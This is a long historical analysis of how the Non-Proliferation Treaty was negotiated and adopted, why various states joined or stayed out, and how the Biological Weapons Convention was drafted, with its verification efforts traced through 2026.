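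The Soviets accepted it on 15 January 1968, on condition that the American delegate publicly repeat a remark that safeguards agreed with the IAEA could not conceivably be anything but IAEA safeguards. The Americans included a modified version of the remark in their statement to the committee.

Six weeks earlier, the United States and Britain had offered to open their civilian nuclear plants to inspection. They were responding to a complaint that could not be addressed in the treaty because the Soviet Union refused to accept safeguards on its territory.

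The committee's other members contributed very little to Article III, and Myrdal was disappointed in it. Sweden had proposed safeguards on all international transfers of nuclear material, including those to nuclear-weapon states, and gradual inspection of these states' civilian plants. The co-chairmen shelved both ideas. Myrdal pointed out that a non-nuclear state could still export uranium, perhaps unknowingly, that ended up in someone else's bombs.

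### What the co-chairmen refused

The United States and the Soviet Union refused to include any specific disarmament measure. India wanted the treaty to end the production of nuclear material for weapons, Romania wanted the nuclear powers to commit themselves to disarm as soon as possible, and Spain wanted them to destroy their weapons. Brazil proposed a UN fund for poorer countries, paid for with the savings from disarmament.

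Brazil and India also wanted non-nuclear states to be free to build nuclear explosives for peaceful purposes. The co-chairmen refused because such a device is indistinguishable from a bomb.

Security guarantees were harder to dismiss, since states giving up nuclear weapons had an obvious interest in protection from them. In February 1966 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, offered to include in the treaty a pledge not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that had none on their territory. Most non-aligned countries favoured this, but the Americans rejected it because it would exclude allies that hosted American weapons. In late 1967 the Americans offered a pledge that covered any non-nuclear state not engaged in an attack assisted by a nuclear power. The Soviets rejected it because it made no exception for countries that hosted nuclear weapons.

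A promise to defend non-nuclear states also alarmed Washington. Rusk told Gromyko in June 1967 that such a promise could bring the United States into conflict with the Soviet Union if Moscow sided with China against India. The two powers and Britain instead offered a Security Council resolution outside the treaty, with parallel declarations. The Council passed the resolution on 19 June 1968 by 10 votes to none, with five abstentions. The American agency itself said that the resolution and declarations added nothing to existing duties under the UN Charter.

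Several allies wanted to make it harder for the treaty to take effect. Italy and West Germany asked that states with advanced nuclear industries ratify first, and Mexico suggested sixty ratifications by states other than the nuclear powers. The co-chairmen settled on forty and did not require that any of them come from states with advanced nuclear industries.

### How the draft left Geneva without the committee's approval

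The American and Soviet co-chairmen controlled the draft throughout and added proposals only when both agreed. In 1967 the Soviets were willing to accept Egyptian amendments tightening Articles I and II, but dropped them when the Americans objected. By the end of that year the two sides had also agreed on most of the changes Mexico wanted, but the Soviets would not formally submit them until Article III was ready.

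The co-chairmen also controlled what other governments saw. The committee normally attached its members' papers to its reports to the General Assembly. In December 1967 the co-chairmen left those papers out to keep the Assembly from debating the treaty too early. Many delegations resented this, having already spent months in Geneva with little to negotiate about.

The two powers worried more about a rival forum, a conference of non-nuclear countries that twenty-one states wanted to hold in March 1968, before the Assembly could take up the treaty. They could not stop the conference, so they agreed to support it if its sponsors moved it to August. In December 1967 the Assembly asked the committee for a full report by 15 March.

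The co-chairmen set the timetable around that deadline. On 15 February they proposed three meetings a week, according to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Sixty-Fifth Meeting* (1968). They would discuss the report between themselves in the last week of February and consult the others in the first week of March. The committee agreed. The final text, now a joint draft, arrived on 11 March, three days before the session ended.

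Not every member of the committee would endorse the treaty. Roshchin had expected this in August 1967, when he told Foster that the committee could not endorse a treaty without unanimity but that they could find a procedural way to report it. An American draft of the report, the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Draft of the Report of the Committee of 18 Nations* (1968), survives in Soviet Politburo records. It included the treaty in the body of the report, as a text that the committee itself was sending to the Assembly. Other members would not agree to this, so the co-chairmen attached the treaty as an annex, and it reached New York as an American and Soviet draft that the committee had discussed.

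### The last changes in New York

The Assembly resumed on 24 April, and the co-chairmen needed votes there. On 13 May their delegations counted only 60 to 80 of the 124 member states as supporters of their resolution endorsing the treaty. Two days later they decided to make what the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency calls "cosmetic changes" to the resolution and the treaty, to win more support without affecting the substance.

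Mexico had meanwhile circulated a new set of amendments among the Latin American delegations. The Americans feared that accepting any of them would encourage others. A Chilean delegate accused the Americans of using "arguments of authority". Mexico agreed to discuss its amendments with the co-chairmen instead of submitting them formally.

On 23 May the two powers agreed on the final changes. They revised the articles on peaceful energy and peaceful explosions, largely as Mexico had proposed. To the preamble they added a paragraph on the UN Charter, proposed by Mexico, and a phrase on nuclear disarmament, proposed by Yugoslavia. The resolution would now "commend" the treaty instead of "endorse" it. The revised version gained twenty more sponsors, thirteen of them Latin American.

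On 12 June 1968 the Assembly adopted it by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against. Brazil, Burma, France, India and Spain were among those that abstained.

### Consultation or a finished bargain?

The British minister Fred Mulley argued that other states had been consulted in substance. In the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Fifty-Eighth Meeting* (1968), he went through the January draft article by article and said that most of the improvements came from proposals made in the committee. He had reason to support the draft, since Britain was a nuclear power and had taken part in the work on safeguards. But Antonio Gómez Robledo of Mexico, which was neither a nuclear power nor allied with either co-chairman's bloc, also welcomed the almost complete adoption of two Mexican amendments.

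Counting successful amendments probably overstates other states' influence, because they did not propose changes they expected to fail. Castañeda said that his proposals would strengthen the treaty without essentially altering its substance. Myrdal spoke of the "need for self-discipline" and of not wasting time on doomed changes. Gómez Robledo called the January version of Article VI little more than a declaration of good intentions, and argued that a treaty concerning the whole world needed full negotiation in a world forum.

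The evidence favours the view that the two powers settled the ban itself before presenting it to other states. Other states did some of the drafting on almost everything else, within limits that the co-chairmen set. Some of the changes they won were substantive. For example, the 25-year term meant that the drafting powers would need the other parties' agreement in 1995 to keep the treaty in force.

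The co-chairmen seem to have conceded more to the states they needed most. The Soviet Union cared most about West Germany, and Roshchin told Foster privately that it would not complete its ratification until the Germans had joined. West German objections could therefore hold up Article III for months. Mexico could deliver Latin American votes in New York.

India had less to bargain with, although the United States wanted its signature. In 1966 the United States changed "nuclear State" to "nuclear-weapon State" in its draft to placate Indian diplomats, and the new term stayed in the treaty. India got neither an end to the production of nuclear material for weapons nor the right to make peaceful explosives. In April 1968 an Indian cabinet committee decided against signing the treaty as it stood, and the changes made in New York that May did not alter that decision.

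## Why did reluctant states join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and why did some refuse?

After the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968, its supporters could no longer offer hesitant governments a better text, so they had to persuade them with inspection terms, promises of protection, pressure on allies and conditions on nuclear trade. Over most of a decade, these measures brought in several countries with advanced nuclear industries. South Africa, Argentina and Brazil held out for more than twenty years and joined after new leaders took a different view of what their countries needed. India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined.

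Most states needed little persuading. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies counts 93 states that signed, most of which had no nuclear industry that could have made a bomb.

### Inspection terms that industry could accept

West Germany, Italy and Japan could probably each have built a bomb within a few years, so a treaty without them would have been worth much less. Article III required them to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities. They would negotiate the details with the IAEA later, so in 1968 nobody knew exactly what the safeguards would involve.

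Inspection seems to have mattered more to reluctant states than the treaty's promises on disarmament and peaceful energy. British records support this for one government. Walker (2020), who edited a selection of them, found that NATO nuclear sharing and safeguards were by far the hardest issues for Britain. The negotiators paid relatively little attention to Articles IV and VI, which contain those promises.

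The joining states helped to write the rules that most affected their factories. In 1970 the IAEA's board set up a committee, open to all the agency's members, to write a model safeguards agreement. About fifty states took part, and they finished in March 1971. The agency published the model in June 1972 as INFCIRC/153.

Under the model, inspectors on routine visits may go only to "strategic points", places in a plant where they can measure nuclear material as it passes. The state and the agency agree on these places beforehand. Researchers at Karlsruhe in West Germany had developed the idea, and the treaty's preamble already endorsed it. A state may turn down an individual inspector. The agency must protect commercial secrets and make full use of the state's own accounts of its nuclear material.

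The model also limits the time that inspectors spend on routine visits. The limit for a power reactor is 50 inspector-days a year. For a plant that handles plutonium, or uranium enriched above 5%, it is 30 × √E inspector-days or 450, whichever is higher. E is the larger of the plant's stock and its yearly throughput, measured in "effective kilograms", a unit that counts plutonium at its full weight and uranium according to its enrichment. The limit is 600 inspector-days a year for a plant with 400 effective kilograms and only twice that for a plant four times as large, which suited countries that planned large plants.

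Under these limits, inspectors mainly checked the material that states had declared, so they did not discover the secret weapons programme in Iraq, a party since 1969, until after the Gulf War of 1991.

West Germany signed the treaty on 28 November 1969, a month after Willy Brandt became chancellor. Brandt wanted better relations with Moscow, while many of the Christian Democrats he had just removed from power opposed the treaty. His government said it would not ratify until the IAEA reached an acceptable agreement with Euratom. The IAEA, Euratom and Euratom's non-nuclear members signed an agreement on 5 April 1973. As the Euratom states had asked in 1967, the IAEA would verify Euratom's findings, partly by observing its inspectors at work.

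West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg all ratified the treaty on 2 May 1975, three days before the first review conference opened in Geneva. Italy had signed in January 1969 and the Benelux countries in August 1968. Spain acceded in November 1987. Its nuclear plants were already under Euratom inspection because it had joined the European Community the year before.

Japan signed on 3 February 1970, a month before the treaty closed for signature, and ratified on 8 June 1976. Its nuclear industry wanted inspection terms no worse than Euratom's, and in 1975 the IAEA agreed to give Japan's national inspectors a role comparable to that of Euratom's. Some conservatives in the ruling party also worried about renouncing nuclear weapons with a nuclear-armed China nearby. In August 1975 President Gerald Ford assured Prime Minister Takeo Miki that the American commitment to defend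 Japan covered nuclear as well as conventional attack.

### Security assurances

Ford's assurance rested on an alliance, but states without a nuclear-armed ally had to rely on more general promises. A positive assurance is a promise to help the victim of a nuclear attack, and a negative assurance is a promise not to use nuclear weapons against a state that has none.

In resolution 255 of June 1968, the Security Council gave a positive assurance, recognising that after a nuclear attack on a non-nuclear state, the Council, and above all its nuclear-armed permanent members, would have to act immediately. But any permanent member could veto such action, and after Beijing took over China's seat in 1971, the permanent members included the country India feared most. India had abstained on the resolution, and few states, if any, appear to have joined the treaty because of it.

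The Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 984 on 11 April 1995, taking note of negative assurances from all five nuclear-weapon states. China's was unconditional, while the other four made an exception for a state that attacked them or their allies in association with a nuclear-weapon state. Most states had already joined the treaty by then, but the five wanted votes at the conference that would meet six days later to decide whether to extend it.

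### Ukraine and the Budapest Memorandum

Ukraine is the main example of a state that made assurances a condition of joining. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads remained in Ukraine, more than Britain, France and China had combined. Moscow still controlled the launch codes. In the Lisbon Protocol of May 1992, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan promised to join the treaty as non-nuclear states.

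Belarus acceded in July 1993 and Kazakhstan in February 1994, but Ukraine's parliament wanted more in return for joining. Under a January 1994 deal with the United States and Russia, Ukraine would receive American money for dismantling missiles, and reactor fuel in return for the uranium in its warheads. In November the parliament approved accession on condition that the nuclear powers also sign a document setting out their security assurances.

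Russia, the United States and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum with Ukraine on 5 December 1994, and Ukraine acceded to the Non-Proliferation Treaty the same day. The three promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, and not to use force or economic coercion against it. They also promised to seek immediate Security Council action if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, and to consult if questions arose about these commitments. They did not promise to defend Ukraine, and American negotiators insisted on the word "assurances" because "guarantees" would have suggested the kind of commitment that NATO members have. The last warheads left Ukraine for Russia in 1996.

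Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in February 2022. In March 2014 President Vladimir Putin suggested that the change of government in Kyiv had created a new state, to which Russia had made no binding promises. Ukraine asked for the consultations that the Budapest Memorandum provided for, but Russia did not attend. Russia vetoed a Security Council draft resolution in 2014 and another in 2022. The United States and Britain armed Ukraine but did not send forces to fight for it.

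Ukraine probably could not have kept the weapons. It would have had to gain control of the warheads and then maintain them while Washington and Moscow both worked against it. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep them, because only a nuclear deterrent could reliably protect it against Russia. Ukraine's leaders may not have given up a usable deterrent, but they did give up bargaining power in return for a promise that Russia broke. Governments offered a similar promise now know that the other signatories may not enforce it.

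### Pressure on allies

South Korea signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature but did not ratify it until 23 April 1975. The United States withdrew one of its two divisions from the country in 1971, and President Park Chung-hee began a secret weapons programme. He tried to buy a reactor from Canada and a French plant for separating plutonium from used fuel. India's nuclear test of 1974 had used plutonium from a reactor that Canada supplied, so the Canadians insisted that South Korea ratify the treaty before they would sell it a reactor.

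Park remained interested in the bomb after South Korea ratified the treaty. His government pursued the French plant until January 1976, when it gave up under American pressure. Washington had warned that the purchase would endanger the wider security relationship and American loans for another reactor. The threat worked because South Korea relied on American troops to deter an invasion from the North.

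Taiwan ratified on 27 January 1970, only nineteen months after signing. It depended on the United States for weapons and reactor fuel, and joining as the Republic of China also supported its claim to represent all of China. Like South Korea, it went on exploring a bomb, and in both cases the United States did more than the treaty to stop the programme. In 1976 Washington made Taiwan promise not to separate plutonium, and in 1988, after a Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected, it had the island's largest research reactor shut down.

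### Nuclear supply

As written, the treaty gave non-members fairly good access to nuclear trade. Article III lets parties sell nuclear material and equipment to any non-nuclear state if safeguards apply to the material involved. A non-member could therefore buy a reactor that was subject to inspection and still run another plant without inspection.

Suppliers were slow to require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities. An American law did so in 1978, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, adopted the same rule in 1992. Buyers still did not have to join the treaty, but they had to accept most of the inspections that came with membership, so they had less reason to stay out.

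Egypt signed the treaty on the first day but waited more than twelve years to ratify it, mainly because Israel had not joined. It ratified on 26 February 1981, two years after making peace with Israel, because President Anwar Sadat wanted power reactors and Western suppliers wanted Egypt in the treaty. Egypt signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States that June, but did not start building its first power reactor until 2022, with Russian help.

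North Korea joined on 12 December 1985 after the Soviet Union offered it power reactors in return. The Soviet Union collapsed before supplying them, so North Korea lost its main reason for joining before it had let in any inspectors under the treaty.

### New leaders and regional settlements

South Africa built six nuclear bombs in secret. F. W. de Klerk, who became president in 1989, ordered their destruction, and the country joined the treaty on 10 July 1991 as a non-nuclear state. It qualified because the treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and South Africa had never exploded one. De Klerk told the public about the bombs only in March 1993.

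F. W. de Klerk explained that the threat to South Africa had gone. Under a December 1988 settlement, Cuban troops were to leave Angola and Namibia was to become independent, and the Cold War was ending. He also wanted to end South Africa's isolation and prepare for majority rule. Some historians suspect that his government did not want to leave bombs to the African National Congress. South Africa's neighbours acceded to the treaty at about the same time: Mozambique in September 1990, Zambia and Tanzania in May 1991, and Zimbabwe that September.

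Argentina and Brazil refused for decades to join the treaty, which denied them the nuclear weapons it allowed five other states. Both had uranium enrichment programmes outside IAEA inspection, and each watched the other's programme. After civilians replaced military rulers, in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985, the two presidents began visiting each other's nuclear plants. In 1991 the two countries created a joint agency to inspect the plants and agreed with the IAEA on safeguards for all their nuclear material.

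Argentina acceded to the treaty on 17 February 1995 and Brazil on 18 September 1998. By then, joining added few duties to those they had already accepted. President Carlos Menem of Argentina also wanted closer relations with Washington and easier access to foreign technology. Brazil's Congress approved accession on the understanding that the nuclear powers would work towards eliminating their weapons.

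### Why France and China waited until 1992

France and China had exploded their first bombs before the 1967 cut-off, so they could join at any time as nuclear-weapon states, without giving up any weapons or accepting compulsory inspections. Their objections were political. France would not endorse a system that the two superpowers had designed, although it said in 1968 that it would behave as if it had joined. China repeated the complaint about monopoly that it had made against the test ban.

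By 1991 France and China were finding it harder to justify staying outside the treaty. Iraq's secret nuclear programme had made proliferation an urgent subject, and governments were criticising both countries' nuclear exports. President François Mitterrand announced in June 1991 that France would join. That left China as the only nuclear-weapon state outside the treaty, while it was trying to recover from its isolation after the Tiananmen massacre of 1989. Its premier, Li Peng, announced in August that it would join too. China acceded on 9 March 1992 and France on 2 August. Joining also gave them a vote at the 1995 conference on extending the treaty.

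### India, Pakistan and Israel

India objected in principle to a treaty with two classes of member, but it also feared China, which had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964. In 1967 an Indian envoy toured the nuclear capitals to ask for protection and came home without a firm commitment. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi told parliament in April 1968 that national security would guide India's decision on the treaty. When India tested weapons in May 1998, Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee pointed to China as a reason in a letter to President Bill Clinton.

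The cut-off date of 1 January 1967 made joining harder still. The State Department justified the date by noting that the General Assembly had just appealed to all states to do nothing that might spread nuclear weapons. India first exploded a nuclear device in 1974, after that date, so it could join only by disarming. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule on full inspections, which has also let India buy foreign reactors and fuel without joining.

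Pakistan has said that it refused to join mainly because India did. It voted for the treaty in the General Assembly in 1968, and for years it offered to join if India joined too. After India defeated Pakistan in 1971 and East Pakistan became Bangladesh, Pakistan's leaders decided they needed a bomb against their larger neighbour. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, about two weeks after India.

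Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, and says it will not be the first to introduce them into the Middle East. Its governments argue that a global treaty does not suit a region where some states reject Israel's existence, and that a zone free of such weapons can come only after a lasting peace. They also say membership has not stopped Israel's enemies from seeking nuclear weapons. Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran were all parties when they came under suspicion, and Iraq and Libya did run secret weapons programmes. American pressure on Israel to sign largely ended in 1969, after President Richard Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached a private understanding.

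### North Korea's withdrawal

Article III required North Korea to start negotiating a safeguards agreement by the day it acceded, and to bring the agreement into force within eighteen months of the start of negotiations. It took more than six years. Inspectors arrived in 1992 and found signs that the country had separated more plutonium than it admitted. When the IAEA demanded access to two more sites, North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would withdraw from the treaty. It suspended that decision in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

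Under an October 1994 deal, North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The deal broke down in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of having a secret uranium enrichment programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors and on 10 January 2003 announced its withdrawal from the treaty. It blamed American hostility and said that only one day remained of the notice it had given in 1993.

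Article X requires a state withdrawing from the treaty to give all parties and the Security Council three months' notice, with a statement of the events behind its decision. The State Department had called the duty to notify the Council a "significant improvement" on the test ban treaty. The duty made little difference when North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The Council imposed no sanctions until October 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test, when it also demanded that the country retract its withdrawal. The parties have never agreed whether the withdrawal was valid.

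### Iran in late 2026

Iran signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature and ratified it on 2 February 1970. It is still a party, but inspectors cannot see most of its important nuclear sites. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. Israel and the United States attacked again on 28 February 2026. On 18 June, Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum on ending the war, but they had not reached a final agreement by the August deadline, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026).

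On 9 September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). The complaint concerned uranium traces at undeclared sites. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports a vote of 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions.

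Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the only site the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected in Iran in the quarter before its board's November meeting was the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. Murphy also reported that Iran had not said what had happened to its highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) states that the agency has never inspected an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025.

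Iranian politicians are openly discussing withdrawal. Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reports that deputies submitted a withdrawal bill in September. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that appoints the supreme leader, called a review of membership an "unavoidable necessity", according to Naharnet's *Clerics say Iran should consider withdrawal from nuclear treaty* (2026). The supreme leader would have the final say. On 23 November the foreign ministry's spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said Iran had not decided to leave, according to a report by the Russian state media outlet Sputnik, *伊朗外交部：伊朗目前仍是《不扩散核武器条约》缔约国，尚未决定退出* (2026).

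Baghaei argued in October that Iran had kept its obligations since 1970 and had still come under military attack, as quoted in Sputnik Iran's *بقائی* (2026). The claim of full compliance is weak, since the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations the day before the 2025 attacks began. But membership did not protect Iran's nuclear plants. The former Iranian negotiator Seyed Hossein Mousavian says Tehran also fears that inspectors' findings would help the United States and Israel choose targets. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group sees the visits to Bushehr as a gesture that concedes little and keeps diplomacy alive while preserving leverage over the sites that matter. Both are quoted in an Al Jazeera article reprinted as Dominican Republic Post's *Iran backs nuclear treaty even as hardliners raise prospect of bomb* (2026).

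### What moved each state

Most governments had several motives, so sorting them by the main one takes some judgement.

| State | Signed | Ratified or acceded | What seems to have moved it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | July 1968 | January 1970 | Own interest: its claim to represent China, and its dependence on Washington |
| South Korea | July 1968 | April 1975 | Threat: loss of a reactor sale |
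| Italy | January 1969 | May 1975 | Benefit: acceptable inspection terms |
| West Germany | November 1969 | May 1975 | Changed view for signature, inspection terms for ratification |
| Japan | February 1970 | June 1976 | Benefit: inspection terms, with an American assurance |
| Egypt | July 1968 | February 1981 | Benefit: access to reactors |
| North Korea | – | December 1985 | Benefit: promised Soviet reactors |
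| South Africa | – | July 1991 | Changed view of its own interest |
| China | – | March 1992 | Changed view of its own interest |
| France | – | August 1992 | Changed view of its own interest |
| Ukraine | – | December 1994 | Assurances, with payment and fear of isolation |
| Argentina | – | February 1995 | Changed view of its own interest |
| Brazil | – | September 1998 | Changed view of its own interest |

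Benefits worked best on states that had already signed and wanted better terms. Threats worked on states that depended on a single protector, and the protector had to repeat them after those states joined. Security assurances were decisive only for Ukraine, which received fuel and money along with them.

The drafting powers could encourage states to change their views, but they had less control over whether this happened. American diplomats, with Soviet help, brokered the 1988 settlement that made South Africa feel safer. They had no comparable success between India and Pakistan or between Israel and its enemies. South Korea and Taiwan also faced dangerous neighbours, but they depended on the United States for their defence, and it could threaten to withdraw its support. India had no such ally in 1968, and the United States chose not to use that threat to make Israel join.

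## What did the Biological Weapons Convention gain and lose by its drafting?

The Biological Weapons Convention began as a British proposal, which the United States and the Soviet Union reworked in 1971. Their version brought the Soviet Union into a ban on a whole class of weapons and bound the drafting powers on the same terms as everyone else. It also dropped an explicit ban on using the weapons and a procedure for investigating attacks without a new Security Council vote. Neither version provided for routine inspection, and the convention still has none.

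### The British proposal

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their manufacture, and many of its parties had reserved the right to retaliate in kind. Most governments wanted any further treaty to cover both types of weapon. Britain proposed to deal with biological weapons first. Zanders (2018), in *The Meaning of ‘Emergency Assistance’*, traces this idea to a meeting of British and American officials in October 1967.

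Chemical weapons were a more awkward subject than biological ones. American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and Egypt was using poison gas in Yemen. A chemical ban would also need intrusive inspections, which the Soviet Union opposed. British officials thought nobody could strictly verify a biological ban anyway. The United States at first objected to a treaty without verification and warned Britain it would attack any such proposal, so in August 1968 Britain submitted only a discussion paper.

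Britain's Fred Mulley presented a full draft in Geneva on 10 July 1969. Its text, reproduced in CBW Events' *July 2019 selections* (2019), banned any use of biological weapons, even in retaliation. It also banned their production and any research aimed at production.

A state that believed it had suffered a biological attack could complain to the UN Secretary-General, who would investigate and report to the Security Council. The Council would authorise such investigations in advance, in a resolution adopted alongside the treaty, so that no permanent member could veto one later. Any other complaint, such as one about a secret factory, would go to the Council first. Mulley explained that a victim would let investigators in, but an accused state might not.

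On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American research to defence. He also supported the aims of the British draft and promised to submit the Geneva Protocol to the Senate, according to the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce, and Britain added them to its draft that August.

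### The Soviet reversal

The Soviet Union and its allies still wanted one treaty for chemical and biological weapons, as did many non-aligned states. But on 30 March 1971 the Soviet bloc submitted a draft covering only biological weapons and toxins. Michael Guhin wrote that day, in *Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff*, that Moscow apparently expected the United States to ratify the Geneva Protocol fairly soon, but the United States did not ratify it until 1975.

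The United States agreed to work from the Soviet draft. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, gave the reasons in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*. The treaty would bind other countries to a policy the United States had already adopted on its own. Effective inspection would have to be "extraordinarily intrusive, to us as well as to the USSR", and the weapons were of doubtful use. All the American agencies therefore considered a complaints procedure adequate. They also thought an article banning use was unnecessary, since a state without the weapons could not use them.

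On 5 August the two powers submitted separate but identical drafts, as they had with the Non-Proliferation Treaty four years earlier. Britain pressed for changes and, according to a *Financial Times* headline listed in CBW Events' *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations*, refused to sponsor the text. The middle column below follows the Office of the Historian's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, and Stockpiling* (1971).

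| Subject | British draft, July 1969 | Joint draft, August 1971 | Convention as opened, April 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production and possession | Banned | Banned | Banned "never in any circumstances" |
| Use | Banned | Preamble only | Preamble only |
| Research aimed at production | Banned | Not mentioned, but development banned | Not mentioned, but development banned |
| Toxins | Not covered until 1970 | Covered | Covered |
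| Complaint by a victim of attack | To the Secretary-General, who investigates | To the Security Council | To the Security Council |
| Complaint about secret production | To the Security Council | To the Security Council | To the Security Council |
| Help for a party in danger | An intention to help after an attack | None | A duty to help after a violation, if the Security Council finds danger |
| Chemical weapons | Negotiate on limits to their use | Negotiate a ban on making and keeping them | The same, with "early agreement" as the aim |

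Like the two powers, many members of the Geneva committee resisted a ban on use. They feared that a second ban would weaken the Geneva Protocol by suggesting that its existing ban was not enough.

The investigation procedure had more support. Argentina, Brazil, Italy, the Netherlands, Nigeria and Sweden all wanted experts to establish the facts before the Security Council made a political judgement, and Japan later agreed. Nigeria preferred the British procedure because, under the other draft, a permanent member could use its veto to delay or prevent an investigation. Hungary, Mongolia and Poland proposed a resolution committing the Council to consider complaints immediately, but it would have left both the fact-finding and the judgement to the Council, which never adopted it.

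### What other states won back

Other states restored the article on assistance. Morocco proposed a new version on 24 August, with support from Argentina, Italy, the Netherlands and Nigeria. Morocco wanted parties to help victims of accidental releases as well as attacks, and later said help should not have to wait for the Security Council. The final Article VII covers danger from any violation of the convention, but the duty to help still depends on a Council decision. The American delegate, James Leonard, said states could send help before the Council decided.

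The joint draft already included a duty to negotiate on chemical weapons, and it went further than Britain's draft by aiming at a ban on their production. The other members strengthened this duty by calling a chemical weapons ban a "recognized objective" in Article IX and describing the biological ban in the preamble as a first possible step towards one. Another addition let parties consult one another through UN procedures, which Egypt had wanted for states that did not communicate directly.

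On 28 September twelve states, now including Britain, submitted the revised text. Joseph Godber, who had defended the Western test ban drafts in 1962, told Parliament that it was the "best available compromise", according to Hansard's *HC Deb 19 November 1971 vol 826 cc232-3W* (1971). He acknowledged that it differed from the British draft mainly on the ban on use and the Secretary-General's role, but thought the final wording went a considerable way towards covering use. The parties later supported his reading, agreeing at a 1996 review conference that the convention in effect prohibits use.

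The General Assembly commended the convention on 16 December 1971 by 110 votes to none, with one abstention, as the legal scholar Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov records. France abstained because the treaty had no international verification. France passed its own law against biological weapons the next year and acceded to the convention in 1984.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union ratified the convention in March 1975 while secretly expanding its biological weapons programme. In 1973 and 1974 it had set up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes and factories that developed weapons alongside the military's laboratories. Their work included anthrax, plague and smallpox, and by the 1980s the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

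In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, in the Urals, and killed at least 66 people. The United States asked for an explanation the following year, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. No state took the case to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was from Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes and defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

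The British procedure would probably not have exposed the Soviet biological weapons program. The Secretary-General could have acted automatically only for a state that believed it had been attacked. A complaint about Biopreparat, or about a leak that killed Soviet citizens, would still have gone to the Security Council.

British ministers had argued that the procedure would also deter production, because a state would see little point in making weapons it could not use undetected. That might have deterred a government planning a deniable attack. But Soviet defectors described weapons intended largely for all-out war with the United States, in which a UN report would hardly have mattered.

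Much of the lost procedure now exists outside the convention. In 1988 the Security Council endorsed a mechanism for the Secretary-General to investigate alleged use of chemical or biological weapons. Complaints about production still go to the Council, which has received only one complaint under the convention. Russia made it in October 2022, alleging that the United States was supporting military biological work in Ukraine. Russia's proposal for an investigation received two votes in favour and three against, with ten abstentions.

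### The failed protocol

The parties began to look seriously at verification in 1991, when they set up a group of government experts known as VEREX. It examined 21 possible measures, including declarations, sampling and inspections. In 1993 it reported that no single measure would be enough, but that some could be useful in combination.

Negotiations on a legally binding protocol began in 1995 in the Ad Hoc Group, which was open to all parties. Under the resulting draft, states would declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, and a new international organisation would visit some of them and investigate suspected violations.

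In one of the BWC Ad Hoc Group's running drafts of a protocol to the convention, the headings for lists of germs, equipment and thresholds were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. Russia wanted agreed lists and thresholds, while other governments worried that cheats could use a permitted quantity to conceal violations. Several developing countries wanted the protocol to loosen Western controls on exports of biological technology.

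In July 2001 the United States rejected the chairman's compromise text, which many other delegations were ready to accept as a basis for agreement. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said it would not deter cheating and would put defence research and commercial secrets at risk. The group worked by consensus, so the negotiations stopped. That December the United States also tried to end the group's mandate, and the review conference was suspended for a year without a result.

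### The working group since 2022

The 2022 review conference was the next to put verification back on the agenda. It set up a working group to examine seven subjects, one of them compliance and verification, and to consider measures "including possible legally-binding measures" (United Nations, 2026). This group also works by consensus.

The working group tried to finish in December 2025 but could not agree on a final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). It met again in February and August 2026. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by the end of August delegations had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft report. This agreement is provisional until they accept the whole document.

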